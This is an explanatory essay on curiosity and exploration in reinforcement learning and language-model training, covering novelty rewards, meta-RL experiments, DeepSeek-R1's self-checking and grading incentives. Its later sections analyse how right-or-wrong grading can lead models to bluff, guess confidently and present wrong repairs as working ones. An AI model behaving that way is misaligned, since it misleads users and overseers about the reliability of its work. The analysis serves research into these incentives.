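Here n(s) is the number of visits to state *s*, so a state the agent has visited four times earns a reward of 1/4 or 1/2. This works well when there are few states. In a video game, the same image may never appear twice, so nearly every count would be 1. Researchers therefore use pseudo-counts, which increase a state's count when the agent visits similar states. Simple counting also fails on static, because every frame is new.

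Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation to measure novelty without counting. They start with a target network, *f*, whose weights are random and never change. They then train a predictor network, f̂, to reproduce the target's output for everything the agent sees. The reward is the predictor's error:

rⁱ = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The target's output has no useful meaning, but it is always the same for the same image. The predictor becomes accurate on the kinds of image it has often trained on, so a large error indicates that the agent has found something unfamiliar. The agent is predicting a fixed property of the current image, not what will happen next, so randomness alone can't keep the error high.

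The method did especially well in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Even without any reward from the game, the agent consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. With both kinds of reward, the best agent often found 22. The table gives average scores at the end of training in four games where rewards are hard to find.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
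| No intrinsic reward | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 0 |
| Prediction error | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 0 |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

Rewarding prediction error made the agent worse at *Montezuma's Revenge* than giving it no intrinsic reward, which is consistent with the agent's tendency to go back and forth between two rooms. Random network distillation beat the average human in two of these games but fell far short of that level in the others. It also needed a lot of experience, with most runs using nearly two billion frames.

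Burda and colleagues found that the agent was good at exploring the results of its next few actions but poor at long plans. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. To finish the level, the player must save two keys for the last two doors and pass up the immediate reward for opening nearer ones. The agent rarely did so, because the novelty of what lay behind the last doors did not make up for the points it would lose on the way.

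Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments remained novel because they are hard to reach and survive, so the agent had seen few of them.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that the method also depends on a suitable choice of random starting weights, and that its reward fades as the predictor becomes accurate everywhere. Noise can still be a problem. In *Beyond Surprise* (2024), Le, Do and colleagues gave agents in a maze an action that showed them a new image of static each time they chose it. The target's output is fixed for each image, but the supply of new images is endless, and the predictor may need a very large number of them before its error falls.

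Random network distillation did poorly in this maze. Le and colleagues improved it by adding a memory of past surprises and rewarding the agent only for surprises unlike those in the memory. This version earned an average of about 0.9 out of a possible 1 for finding the goal. An agent with no intrinsic reward earned 0.85, more than any curious agent except Le and colleagues', including one rewarded for disagreement between models. A curiosity reward may therefore hurt performance more than it helps in a very noisy environment where an agent can find the goal without help.

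### Rewarding control

Empowerment is a related intrinsic reward that measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, trace the idea to a 2005 paper by Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv. Its usual one-step form is:

rⁱ = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here I(A; S′ | s) is the mutual information between the agent's action and the next state, or how many bits of information the action gives about the result. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If a robot can move reliably to any of four neighbouring squares, its empowerment is 2 bits. In a dead end where three of those moves hit a wall, the robot can only stay put or leave, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

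An agent with this reward seeks places where it has many options and avoids getting trapped. It has no reason to watch a television that changes channel at random, because pressing the button gives it no control over what appears. If the remote control works and offers eight channels, the same television provides 3 bits of empowerment, even if the agent has seen every programme. So empowerment can keep an agent in a place where it has nothing left to learn. The agent needs to know what its actions do before it can calculate its empowerment, so it has to explore by some other means first.

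### Robots trained by curiosity

Games have levels and scores that guide the player. To see what curiosity would produce without that guidance, Groth and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm and a simulated humanoid with prediction error as the only reward. Each trained for 100,000 episodes, which lasted up to 20 seconds for the arm and 10 for the humanoid.

The arm had two cubes within reach and soon began pushing them around. After about 15,000 episodes it had come to prefer the red cube and was lifting it for sustained periods, and after 25,000 it could pick up a cube reliably. Later it carried cubes out of the workspace, balanced them on their edges and corners, and began to move both at once. The humanoid spent its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance. It then learned to walk, stand on one leg, catch itself when falling backwards, and sit down. It focused on balance early on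 partly because an episode ended when it was about to fall, so staying upright gave it more time to earn reward.

The agents did not keep these skills. Once the model could predict what happens when the arm lifts a cube, lifting earned little reward, and further training replaced it with other behavior. Groth and colleagues dealt with this by saving a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. They then trained a new policy to lift the red cube, with five saved copies available to help it explore. Copies saved between episodes 10,000 and 30,000 helped about as much as a series of hand-designed intermediate rewards.

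*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) measured how much curiosity adds when a robot also has a task. The researchers trained simulated robots to obey commands such as "watch magenta pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five objects made 180 possible commands. The researchers had the robots practise 60 of these, then tested them on the other 120.

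All the robots received an extrinsic reward for carrying out a command and an intrinsic reward for varying their movements. Some also received a curiosity reward, which was the amount by which each new observation changed the network's estimate of the robot's situation. This resembles information gain, but it concerns the robot's current situation more than how its world works in general. The curiosity reward covered vision, touch and the position of the arm, and in one condition it also covered a voice that told the robot what it had just done.

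After 60,000 rounds of training, the robots with the full curiosity reward succeeded at 85.1% of the commands they had not practised, while those without it succeeded at 41%. After 120,000 rounds, the robots without curiosity had almost caught up to that 85.1%, succeeding at 80.8%. Curiosity therefore mainly made learning faster, and ordinary reward combined with varied movement eventually led to similar generalisation. Needing less training could still be decisive for a physical robot, which can't practise as easily as a simulated one.

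### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Developers often train language models on maths problems by rewarding correct final answers. The model may then settle early on one way of solving problems and stop trying others. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with a method called Curiosity-Driven Exploration. They first tried visit counts, which track how often the model has produced similar chains of reasoning. This failed because their numerical summaries of the reasoning were too similar, so most answers ended up in the same few groups.

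Their method instead uses two signals from the training process. One is perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model considered its own answer. The bonus is the average surprisal of the tokens in the answer:

B = −(1/T) · Σₜ log π(oₜ | o₁ … oₜ₋₁, q)

Here *q* is the question, oₜ is token number *t* of the answer, *T* is the number of tokens, and π is the model's probability for each token. A model that earned this bonus without limit could simply write strange answers. Dai and colleagues therefore cap it at a fraction of the ordinary reward, *r*:

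total reward = r + ω · min( |r|/κ, α · B )

κ sets the cap, α scales the bonus, and ω sets its weight, which falls during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, ω is 1 and κ is 4. A right answer then earns 1.25 if the model gave it a very low probability, but little more than 1 if the model gave it a very high one. A wrong answer earns −0.75 if its probability was very low, but close to −1 if it was very high. The bonus thus favours unusual correct answers and leaves confident mistakes with the lowest reward.

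The other signal comes from the critic, a network that estimates from a partly written answer how much reward the finished answer will earn. Dai and colleagues give the critic several output heads and train each on a different random part of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of their estimates:

B = std( V₁, …, V_K )

The heads tend to agree about kinds of answer that have come up often and disagree about unfamiliar ones. Under simplifying assumptions, Dai and colleagues prove that a bonus based on this disagreement is equivalent to one based on visit counts. As expected, the average disagreement fell during training.

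They tested both bonuses on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, using four sets of maths problems. The perplexity bonus raised its average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%. With a different training algorithm, a critic with 16 heads raised it from 46.5% to 48.6%. The perplexity bonus added 2.5 percentage points on each of two recent years of AIME, a difficult American school competition. That is less than one extra correct answer out of the 30 questions set each year. The results table gives no margins of error, and such small improvements might not carry over to larger models.

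The effect of the perplexity bonus depended heavily on its timing. When its weight stayed constant throughout training, average accuracy was 48.2%, no better than without the bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong at first and then removed it abruptly. The model therefore earned reward only for correct answers in the last part of training, which makes it less likely that it kept a drive to explore afterwards.

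With the perplexity bonus, the model also stayed more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones throughout training, as measured by the probabilities it gave them. In ordinary training, this difference was present early on but shrank and eventually disappeared. This could affect whether a model checks its work, because an agent can't judge when another test is worthwhile if its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy.

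Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, object to calling a perplexity bonus curiosity. Perplexity measures how unlikely the model was to produce its own output, and that can depend on things unrelated to what it knows about the world. A code agent could earn the bonus by writing an unusual fix and never running it. They argue that a curious agent chooses actions likely to improve its predictions of how its environment will respond.

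They accept that such methods can be useful, for example by broadening the search for solutions and helping a model avoid getting stuck, and the results of Dai and colleagues are consistent with this. The objection also applies less strongly to disagreement among the critic's heads, because they predict whether an answer will turn out to be correct, which the model does not decide. Even so, the bonus encourages varied attempts during training, and higher maths scores do not show that the trained model would investigate anything on its own.

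Other recent systems base the reward on what happens outside the model. Amayuelas and colleagues describe AutoDiscovery, in which a language model rates its belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data. The change in belief is the reward, which guides the search for further hypotheses. In WorldLLM, a language model keeps a written list of hypotheses about how its environment responds and revises them as results come in. An agent explores using only intrinsic rewards based on those hypotheses. Prediction error worked best as the reward, while learning progress did worse because it was difficult to estimate.

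## Can exploration arise from ordinary reward?

An agent may learn to explore without a curiosity bonus. If it earns reward only for completing tasks, it should learn to explore wherever that helps it complete more of them, as it would learn any other useful skill.

Suppose a code agent must install some software and earns 1 point for each installation that works. It can use a familiar tool that has a 60% chance of working each time, or an unfamiliar one that either always works on this system or never does, with equal probability. For a single installation, the familiar tool is better because it earns 0.6 points on average, while the unfamiliar one earns 0.5. For three installations on the same system, the better strategy is to try the unfamiliar tool first, keep using it if it works, and switch to the familiar one if it doesn't. This earns 2.1 points on average, compared with 1.8 for using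 the familiar tool every time. Training on the total reward would therefore favour trying the unfamiliar tool first, although none of the reward is for learning.

As with any reusable knowledge, this works only if the agent remembers the result and its training counts the reward from later installations. The system must also stay the same, or the first result won't help predict the second.

### When an agent would learn to explore

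Gwern's comment under *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* generalizes these conditions. The environment must be novel enough that the agent can't rely on a fixed solution, but predictable enough for what it learns to be useful. The agent must be able to turn what it learns into reward. Plants can't do this, and Gwern notes that they are never curious. The agent must also remember what it learns, and it must last long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of learning, which would explain why young animals are more curious than old ones. If any of these conditions is missing, curiosity is not useful and training will not produce it.

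Gwern then argues that AI systems may need little individual curiosity even where animals need a lot. A kitten has to learn to hunt by playing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it. A robot cat could start with the weights of a trained one and adjust within minutes to small differences in its body. Many copies could also pool their experience, so occasional random actions by each copy might provide enough exploration. Or each copy could commit to a different hypothesis and act on it until it succeeded or failed, and the shared model would learn from the results. The group would explore efficiently even though each copy looked closed-minded.

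This argument is stronger for general knowledge than for local facts. A thousand copies of a code agent may between them encounter every common kind of bug, and their developer can train the next version on what happened. But if only one copy ever works on a company's private codebase, the others have no experience of it to share, so that copy will have to find out for itself how the code behaves.

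### Greedy agents that explore

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether a purely greedy agent would explore. They expected exploration to require an environment that stays the same for a while, a memory of earlier episodes, and training that credits an early action with rewards that arrive much later.

One task was a row of three slot machines, each with its own fixed chance of paying out. The chances stayed the same for a block of episodes, 30 on average, and then changed. The other task was Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. Reaching the goal in *t* steps earned a reward of 1/*t*. The grid also stayed the same for a block of episodes.

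The agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, adapted to estimate the value of each possible action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. It always took the action with the highest estimate, with no curiosity bonus or deliberate randomness. In the table, 0 is the average score of an agent that acts at random, and 1 is the score of an agent that follows the best strategy from the start.

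| | Slot machines | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Full set-up (blocks of 30 episodes, memory of 1,024 tokens) | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Blocks of 3 episodes | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| New environment every episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Training on the current episode's reward only | no appreciable drop | 0.41 |

On the slot machines, the full agent beat Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which scored 0.61. When the agent's memory was limited to 32 tokens, the agent's score fell to about zero.

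These scores are indirect evidence of exploration, because an agent could lose reward by failing to use information as well as by failing to seek it. When the slot machines changed every episode, no strategy could have beaten chance, and the standard methods scored about zero too. The agent's choices are better evidence. When Rentschler and Roberts ran it repeatedly on the same machines, its choices varied widely at first and became consistent as results came in. In Frozen Lake, it typically started by visiting a broad range of squares and later kept to routes that led to the goal. In some runs it never found the goal, and it sometimes wasted many moves walking into walls. In others it found the goal early by luck and then stopped exploring.

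The slot-machine agent explored even when training ignored all later episodes, which Rentschler and Roberts had not expected. They suggest an explanation based on Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one plausible payout for each machine from its current beliefs and plays the machine with the highest draw. A machine the player knows little about will sometimes get a high draw, so the player tries it without planning to learn from it. Rentschler and Roberts propose that the network's value estimates vary with the details of the preceding text in a way that resembles these random draws. That text differed from run to run because they filled the agent's memory with randomly generated episodes before each test.

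They acknowledge that this explanation has no theoretical proof. If it is right, some of the agent's exploration is a by-product of variable estimates, and the agent need not be calculating the value of information. This effect did not fully replace long-term reward in Frozen Lake, where the agent must make several moves before exploring becomes useful.

Their agent also learned from recorded episodes in which every action was random, so the experimenters had already supplied the exploration that training needed. An agent that gathers its own training data can't learn about things it never encounters. Pîslar and colleagues found that Atari agents that always took the action they rated best during training learned less well than agents that sometimes switched to an exploring mode. Ordinary reward can thus reinforce exploration, but something else, such as random sampling, has to produce it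 first.

### Learning how to learn

Rentschler and Roberts used meta-reinforcement learning, which means training across many varied environments so that the agent learns how to learn within a new one. Researchers were already training neural networks this way in 2016. One common form works as follows:

1. The developer picks an environment from a large collection, such as one particular maze.
2. The agent attempts it several times. Its weights stay fixed, but the record of earlier attempts remains in its input.
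3. The developer adds up the reward from all the attempts.
4. The developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring sequences of attempts more likely, then picks another environment.

During step 2, the agent's weights are fixed, so it can improve only by in-context learning, which means learning from its current input. Because the maze changes from one sequence to the next, memorising a route doesn't help. Training instead favours general methods, such as looking around on the first attempt and going straight to the goal on the second.

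Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, write the total that an action should help to maximise as, in simplified form:

Gₙ = gₙ + γ · gₙ₊₁ + γ² · gₙ₊₂ + …

Here gₙ is the reward the agent earns in the rest of the current attempt, the later terms are its rewards from the following attempts, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much those later rewards count. When γ is 0, this is ordinary training on single attempts. In the installation example, trying the unfamiliar tool first is better if γ is above about 0.37.

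### Early tests on language models

Language models explored poorly in early tests without such training. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 by having them repeatedly choose which button to press. In the harder version, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. The models read the history of presses and payouts in their prompt, and most runs lasted 100 rounds.

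With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 usually settled on a button too soon. In more than 60% of its 500-round runs, it pressed the best button a few times and then never again. Longer runs would not fix this, because the model had stopped trying that button. Some prompts produced the opposite failure, where the model kept pressing all the buttons about equally often and ignored the results.

On the harder version, only GPT-4 explored successfully, and only with a prompt that suggested balancing exploration and exploitation, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and summarized each button's average payout. With this prompt, it ignored the best button for the whole second half in only 3% of 200-round runs. This rose to 12% when the prompt gave the raw history instead of the summary.

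All three models date from 2023, so these results don't show what current models can do. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports a subtler fault in which semantic priors, the expectations a model brings to the words it is given, bias how it explores.

### Teaching language models to gather information

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to teach exploration through varied tasks. Their method, PAPRIKA, uses ten groups of tasks, including twenty questions, Battleship, Mastermind, a murder mystery and a customer-service problem. In each group, the model has to uncover something hidden.

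The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, try most of the training tasks 20 times each with high randomness. For each task, they took the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns and paired it with a randomly chosen worse one. They then trained it to imitate the successful attempts and to prefer them to the worse ones. Training on about 22,500 recorded attempts raised the model's average success rate across the ten groups by 47% of the original rate. Its scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

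To test whether this was a general skill, Tajwar and colleagues trained the model on nine groups and tested it on the tenth. One group was a slot-machine task in which the model had 20 plays to work out which machine was best. After training only on the other groups, its success rate on this task rose from 42.25% to 62.25%. But it barely improved on Mastermind, so what it learned did not transfer equally well to every task.

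The "curiosity" in their title is narrower than the kind an intrinsic reward encourages. They want the model to gather only the information it needs for the task, so they select its shortest successful attempts, which penalises needless questions. The method also depends on the original model sometimes exploring well by chance, because the model can only imitate successes it has already produced.

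Jiang and colleagues used a method called LaMer to train an agent, based on the small model Qwen3-4B, over up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the agent wrote a note about what had gone wrong and what to do next, and kept it for the following attempt. They also rewarded each note according to how well the next attempt went. The tasks included Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and Webshop (a simulated shopping site). The researchers trained the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning methods on an equal number of attempts, and the table compares LaMer with the best of these.

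| | Ordinary training: first attempt | Ordinary training: within three | LaMer: first attempt | LaMer: within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, the LaMer agent did worse than the ordinary agent on its first attempt but much better overall, as one would expect if it was giving up some early success to learn. Its training objective makes this worthwhile because it also rewards success on later attempts, discounted by a factor γ. Suppose a success scores 1 point on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, using the default γ of 0.6. The LaMer agent then averages 0.60 points in Minesweeper and the ordinary agent 0.54.

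Exploration can't explain all of the gain. Sokoban shows the whole board from the start, so the agent has no hidden facts to uncover, and it probably improves there by learning from its own mistakes. Its Sokoban success rate was 56.4% when it kept only its notes, compared with 34.8% when it kept only the raw record of its attempts.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much each agent's attempts at the same task varied. The original model's attempts varied most, the ordinarily trained agent's varied least, and the LaMer agent's fell in between. The original model rarely succeeded at these tasks, so variety alone was not enough for success.

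The test on unfamiliar tasks used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with two kinds of chore left out of training. The LaMer agent succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object and putting it somewhere, compared with 58.1% for the ordinary agent. On tasks that involved moving two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. These chores resemble the ones in training, so the test measures transfer only to similar tasks. LaMer also took about twice as long to train, because its attempts had to run one after another.

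*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on some games transfers to others. The models trained on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, with three attempts at each problem and a reward equal to the number of successes. The test games were Mastermind and a maze in which the agent could see only the squares next to it. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rates on the third attempt.

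| | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 27% |
| Training on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Training across three attempts | 55% | 59% |

A larger, 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on average across the two games. The Mastermind result is much better than PAPRIKA's, although the training set included Wordle, which also requires working out a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses.

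Lin and colleagues counted how many new squares a model visited in a maze after failing its first attempt. The untrained model averaged 1.64, the model trained on single attempts 4.11, and the model trained across attempts 4.69. So most of the increase came from ordinary single-attempt training, perhaps partly because it made the model better at moving around mazes. Training across attempts added less exploration, and its larger benefit may have been helping the model use what it found.

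All these environments are small games or simulations with clear rules and quick feedback. *MAGE* (2026) extends the approach to games against opponents, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) extends it to agents that search for information. But a code agent may work for hours before anyone scores the result, and it may never get a second attempt at the same bug. Its training would then lack the quick feedback and repeated attempts that helped make exploration worthwhile in these experiments.

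### When evolution chooses the reward

The experiments so far held the reward fixed and let the agent's behaviour change. Evolution can also change what an animal finds rewarding. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, imitated this process with a search over reward functions, the rules that assign reward to what the agent does. They scored each reward function by how well an agent that learned from it did at a separate goal, which they called fitness:

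r* = the reward function *r* that maximises E[ F(h) ]

Here *h* is the history of one agent's life while it learns from *r*, F is its fitness, and E is the average over environments. An agent with a short life or a poor model of the world may achieve more fitness if it is rewarded for something in addition to fitness, so fitness itself may not be the best reward.

In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in three corridors. The worm was at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only from the worm's square. After the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The search for a reward function could combine a reward for eating with a reward for taking actions that the bird had not recently taken from its current square.

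| Reward | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 408.7 |

The best combination weighted eating at 0.147 and doing something not done recently at 0.989. The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because it planned as if its current observation contained all the relevant information and so expected food in places where it had eaten before. The novelty reward kept the bird moving through the corridors without correcting this mistake.

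In a second experiment, an agent could get food only by opening a box and eating immediately. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty when it had just opened a box than at most other times, so the agent learned to find and open boxes before they held any food and was ready when food appeared. Some other reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents spent too little time eating.

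Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to fitness. They also say that a major function of intrinsic reward is to make up for an agent's limitations. For example, if the bird could remember which corridors it had checked and plan accordingly, it would have reason to search the others even if eating were its only reward. A designer who wants the benefits of curiosity could therefore either add a novelty reward or give the agent better memory and planning.

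Another commenter under Soares's post objects that an AI must become capable before planning can lead it to behave curiously, and that a curiosity drive is a very effective way to make it capable. The bird experiment supports the claim that a curiosity reward can help a limited agent, but it doesn't show that a developer's search would select such a reward for a language model, which starts with far more knowledge and can keep notes.

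### Calculation, habit or accident

These experiments show that ordinary reward can produce exploratory behaviour, at least in small environments, but they don't establish why a trained agent explores. Before one move, a maze agent trained by Lin and colleagues wrote that it had gone up from the same square earlier and failed, so this time it would explore to the right. This could be instrumental information-seeking or a simple habit of doing something new after a failure, since the training would have reinforced either one. The agent's written reasoning can't rule out a habit, because a model's reasoning may not reflect what determines its choice. The slot-machine agent may have explored because its estimates varied, without calculating that exploring would help or having a drive to explore.

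Making the information useless would help to separate these explanations, as it does in animal experiments. An experimenter could tell the maze agent that it was on its last attempt, then show it a safe route to the goal and an unexplored passage. An agent that explores only to do better later should take the safe route, while one that has acquired a drive to explore might still try the passage. Similarly, if the worms always appeared in the same corridor, the bird might keep visiting the other two because it would still earn a novelty reward for doing so.

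## Does training favour a checked answer or a plausible one?

When a language model trains on questions with known answers, a grader usually scores only the final answer, not how the model reached it. Whether the model learns to check its work then depends on whether checking raises its score.

Suppose the code agent's first attempt is right 80% of the time, and the grader gives 1 point for a working repair and 0 for anything else. Suppose also that the agent can run a test that catches half of the wrong repairs. If it can fix half of the repairs the test catches, its success rate rises to 85%, and training will favour testing. If it can't fix any of them, it loses nothing by submitting them anyway, because a wrong repair scores the same as no repair. The same grading can therefore train a model to check its work on problems it can solve and to present wrong answers as working ones on the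 rest.

### Checking that emerged in training

The best-known example of a model learning to check itself is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the company DeepSeek. The company applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked examples. It told the new model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to write out its reasoning before its answer, but did not tell it to check anything. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. In coding, the grader could run the model's code on test cases. The model also earned some reward for using the required format.

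The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm rated each one against the others:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here *r* is the reward for one answer. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and the format reward is the same for all, each right answer gets a rating of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes everything in the right answers more likely, including any re-checking. If answers with re-checking are right more often, re-checking will become more common even though no part of the reward is given for it.

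Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it more often reviewed earlier steps and tried alternative approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In an example from this period, the model stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, declared an "aha moment" and started again from the first step.

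A simpler explanation for some of the growth in length is that DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer after about 8,200 steps. Both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The reward also included no penalty for long answers, so the model could add checks up to the limit without losing reward. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, still reasoned too much about simple questions, as one would expect without such a penalty.

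### How much was already in the base model?

DeepSeek presented self-checking as emerging from reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested this by giving 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model before that training. The model already produced a fair number of self-reflections, with words such as "aha" and "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites other experiments with similar findings from the very start of training.

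DeepSeek's own appendix supports this. The pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, including many written-out chains of reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that this material enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made an existing behaviour much more common. This matches the experiments on exploration, in which reward could reinforce exploring only after something else had produced it.

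*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model, but that reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. This is only weak evidence that re-checking doesn't help, because a model may reconsider more often when a question is hard. A better test would compare answers to the same question with and without re-checking. Counting words like "wait" is also a crude measure of re-checking. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that "wait" or "alternatively" often signals reconsideration. However, a model can write "wait" and then repeat the same mistake.

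The model's re-checking missed many errors. When DeepSeek had the model answer each AIME question 16 times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. This means that on some questions the model usually found the right answer but sometimes gave a wrong one that its re-checking had not caught.

### When guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most grading encourages models to bluff. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

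Their explanation begins with pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from anyone else's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to invent at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but a grader that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else discourages this. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better however small *p* is.

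Now suppose a wrong answer loses *k* points:

expected score of answering = p − k · (1 − p)

This is above 0 only when p > k/(1 + k). A grader who wants the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold *t* can therefore set the penalty at:

k = t / (1 − t)

| Answer only if more confident than | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 point |
| 75% | 3 points |
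| 90% | 9 points |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. The 75% row matches the earlier example in which the code agent earned 10 points for a right repair and lost 30 for a wrong one. As in that example, when wrong answers are penalised, a model also gains by finding out that it doesn't know, since it can then withhold its answer.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave only right-or-wrong marks, with no credit for expressing uncertainty. One of the nine, SWE-bench, grades software repairs by running unit tests. On any of the nine, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that indicates when it is unsure. Letting the model search for answers doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still scores better whenever the search is inconclusive. Kalai and colleagues propose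 adding penalties for wrong answers to existing tests and stating the confidence threshold in the question. If the threshold isn't stated, whether a cautious or a bold model scores better will depend on the size of the hidden penalty.

The argument shows how a model should behave to score well, but not how much real models guess because of grading. Developers can also grade answers differently in training than public tests do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a second route to the same result. When another model provides the reward, it may score confident, detailed answers above accurate ones, and training will then produce detailed fabrications.

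### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers. The testing firm scores a model by subtracting the percentage of questions it gets wrong from the percentage it gets right, so a wrong answer loses 1 point and guessing should stop below 50% confidence. It also reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

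The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports high rates for OpenAI's newest models, with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The table adds two Anthropic and two Google models, using data from the test's results page and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published scores.

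| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | ≈12% | ≈57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ≈65% | ≈17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | ≈4% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | ≈2% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest hallucination rate of these four models, but it gave fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5 because it answered more questions correctly. It also had the highest overall score on the test, at 67. The Gemini models were wrong far less often, but they may have declined some questions they would have answered correctly.

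A high rate does not by itself show that a model bluffs. Suppose a model is 80% sure of each of its answers, and 80% of them are correct. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, it should answer every question. Its hallucination rate would then be 100%, because it would never decline a question that it couldn't answer correctly. The measure counts a blind guess and a well-founded but false belief in the same way. Other measures produce very different numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company soon changed to 2%. Artificial Analysis put the same model at 50%.

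Models have nevertheless improved quickly. When the firm launched the first version of the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate. The earlier model must therefore have given many wrong answers that a better-trained model could avoid.

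Grading has begun to change too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in the firm's main ranking, and a low hallucination rate another 5%. Developers that want to rank highly now have some reason to train their models to admit ignorance.

### Correcting mistakes without outside help

Even when grading makes checking worthwhile, a model has to check well enough to benefit. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right and then reviews every answer. If it corrects 30% of its wrong answers but spoils 10% of its right ones, it gains 6 and loses 8, which lowers its score to 78. For the review to help at this level of accuracy, the share of wrong answers it corrects must be more than four times the share of right answers it spoils.

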